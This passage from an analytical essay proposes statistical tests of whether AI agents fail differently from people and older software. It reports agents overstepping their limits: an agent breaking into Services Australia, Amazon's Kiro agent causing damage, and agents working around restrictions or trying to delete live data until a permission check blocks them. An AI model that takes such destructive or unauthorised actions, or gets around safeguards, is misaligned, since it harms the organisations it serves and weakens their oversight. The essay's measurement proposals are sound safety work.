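The research company Forrester predicted more firmly that agentic AI would cause a public breach in 2026. Its analyst Paddy Harrington, quoted by Greenberg in *Forrester*, expected such breaches to come from "a cascade of failures" rather than from one employee's mistake. The OpenAI agent's break-in at Services Australia that June arguably fulfilled the prediction. But the prediction was easy to get right, because it required only one breach anywhere in the world while use was growing fast. If the expected number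 of such breaches was three, the chance of at least one was 95%.

Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Polls measure incidents per person, so growth in the number of agents can't inflate the results the way it inflates a count of news reports. But the polls were only three months apart, and they would miss breaches that the victims don't know about.

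Two forecasts in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) would make better tests. One is that an agent will fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks after a month of working for customers, with no change to its underlying model. That would be reliability growth through use, which nobody has clearly shown for agents. With a β of 0.5, halving the failure rate takes four times as much cumulative use, so the agent would have to do three times as much work in that month as it had done before. The other forecast is that a US regulator or exchange will attribute an abnormal stock move to correlated orders from retail investors' AI agents. This would be a correlated failure without an outage. The report's publishers will grade both forecasts in 2027.

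### Measurements that could settle the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor view AI as normal technology, while the opposing view holds that agents fail in new ways. The two views predict different values for some measurable quantities. The thresholds below are judgments, but setting them before the data arrive makes the result harder to explain away.

| Measurement | Favors continuity with older systems | Favors a difference in kind |
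|---|---|---|
| Growth in incidents when use grows 4.6 times | Below 2.9 times | Above 4.6 times |
| Harmful incidents per change, agents compared with people who have the same permissions | Less than twice as many | More than five times as many |
| Share of harmful incidents in which the agent worked around a restriction | Below 10% | Above 25% |
| Monthly incidents after a model update, if the usual average is 20 | Below 30 | 35 or more |

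The figure of 2.9 corresponds to a β of 0.7, which NIST's rule of thumb gives for minimally effective improvement programs. Growth above 4.6 times would mean the failure rate was rising. The comparison works only if companies report a constant share of incidents and the agents' permissions and run lengths don't change much. Otherwise, a company that gave its agents more freedom could mistake the effect of that decision for a flaw in the model.

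Comparing how often agents and people cause harmful incidents would test Amazon's defense of Kiro, that an engineer with the same access could have caused the same damage. Detecting a twofold difference would take about 68 incidents across both groups. If people cause one harmful incident per 10,000 changes, Amazon would need about 230,000 changes from each group. AWS estimates that Amazon deploys well over 100 million changes a year. Amazon could therefore probably gather enough data within weeks if it recorded whether a person or an agent made each change. It would also have to compare similar tasks, because engineers may keep the riskiest changes for themselves.

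Workarounds matter because permissions and backups protect less against an agent that looks for a way around them. In a sample of 100 harmful incidents, if 10% involved workarounds, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. At 25% it would be about eight, so the sample is large enough to tell the two shares apart. The incidents should come from companies that report every case, since news reports and research demonstrations overrepresent unusual ones.

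A jump in incidents after a model update would point to a shared fault. If incidents are independent and average 20 a month, chance would produce a month with 35 or more only about once in 56 years. A surge in use could also produce such a month, so attributing it to a shared fault would require evidence that the incidents had a common cause or fell mainly on companies that had adopted the new model.

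Near misses could provide evidence sooner. Nash recommends comparing them with actual incidents, because near misses show how often a system comes close to failing and what prevents it. For agents, a near miss might be an attempt to delete live data that a permission check blocked. If a company has 100 blocked attempts for every incident, it can detect a change in attempts with about a hundredth of the use it would need to detect the same percentage change in incidents. Blocked attempts would be a good guide to incidents only if the two rise and fall together. That may not hold, since two models in Anthropic's tests had nearly the same rate of minor lapses but differed greatly in severe ones.
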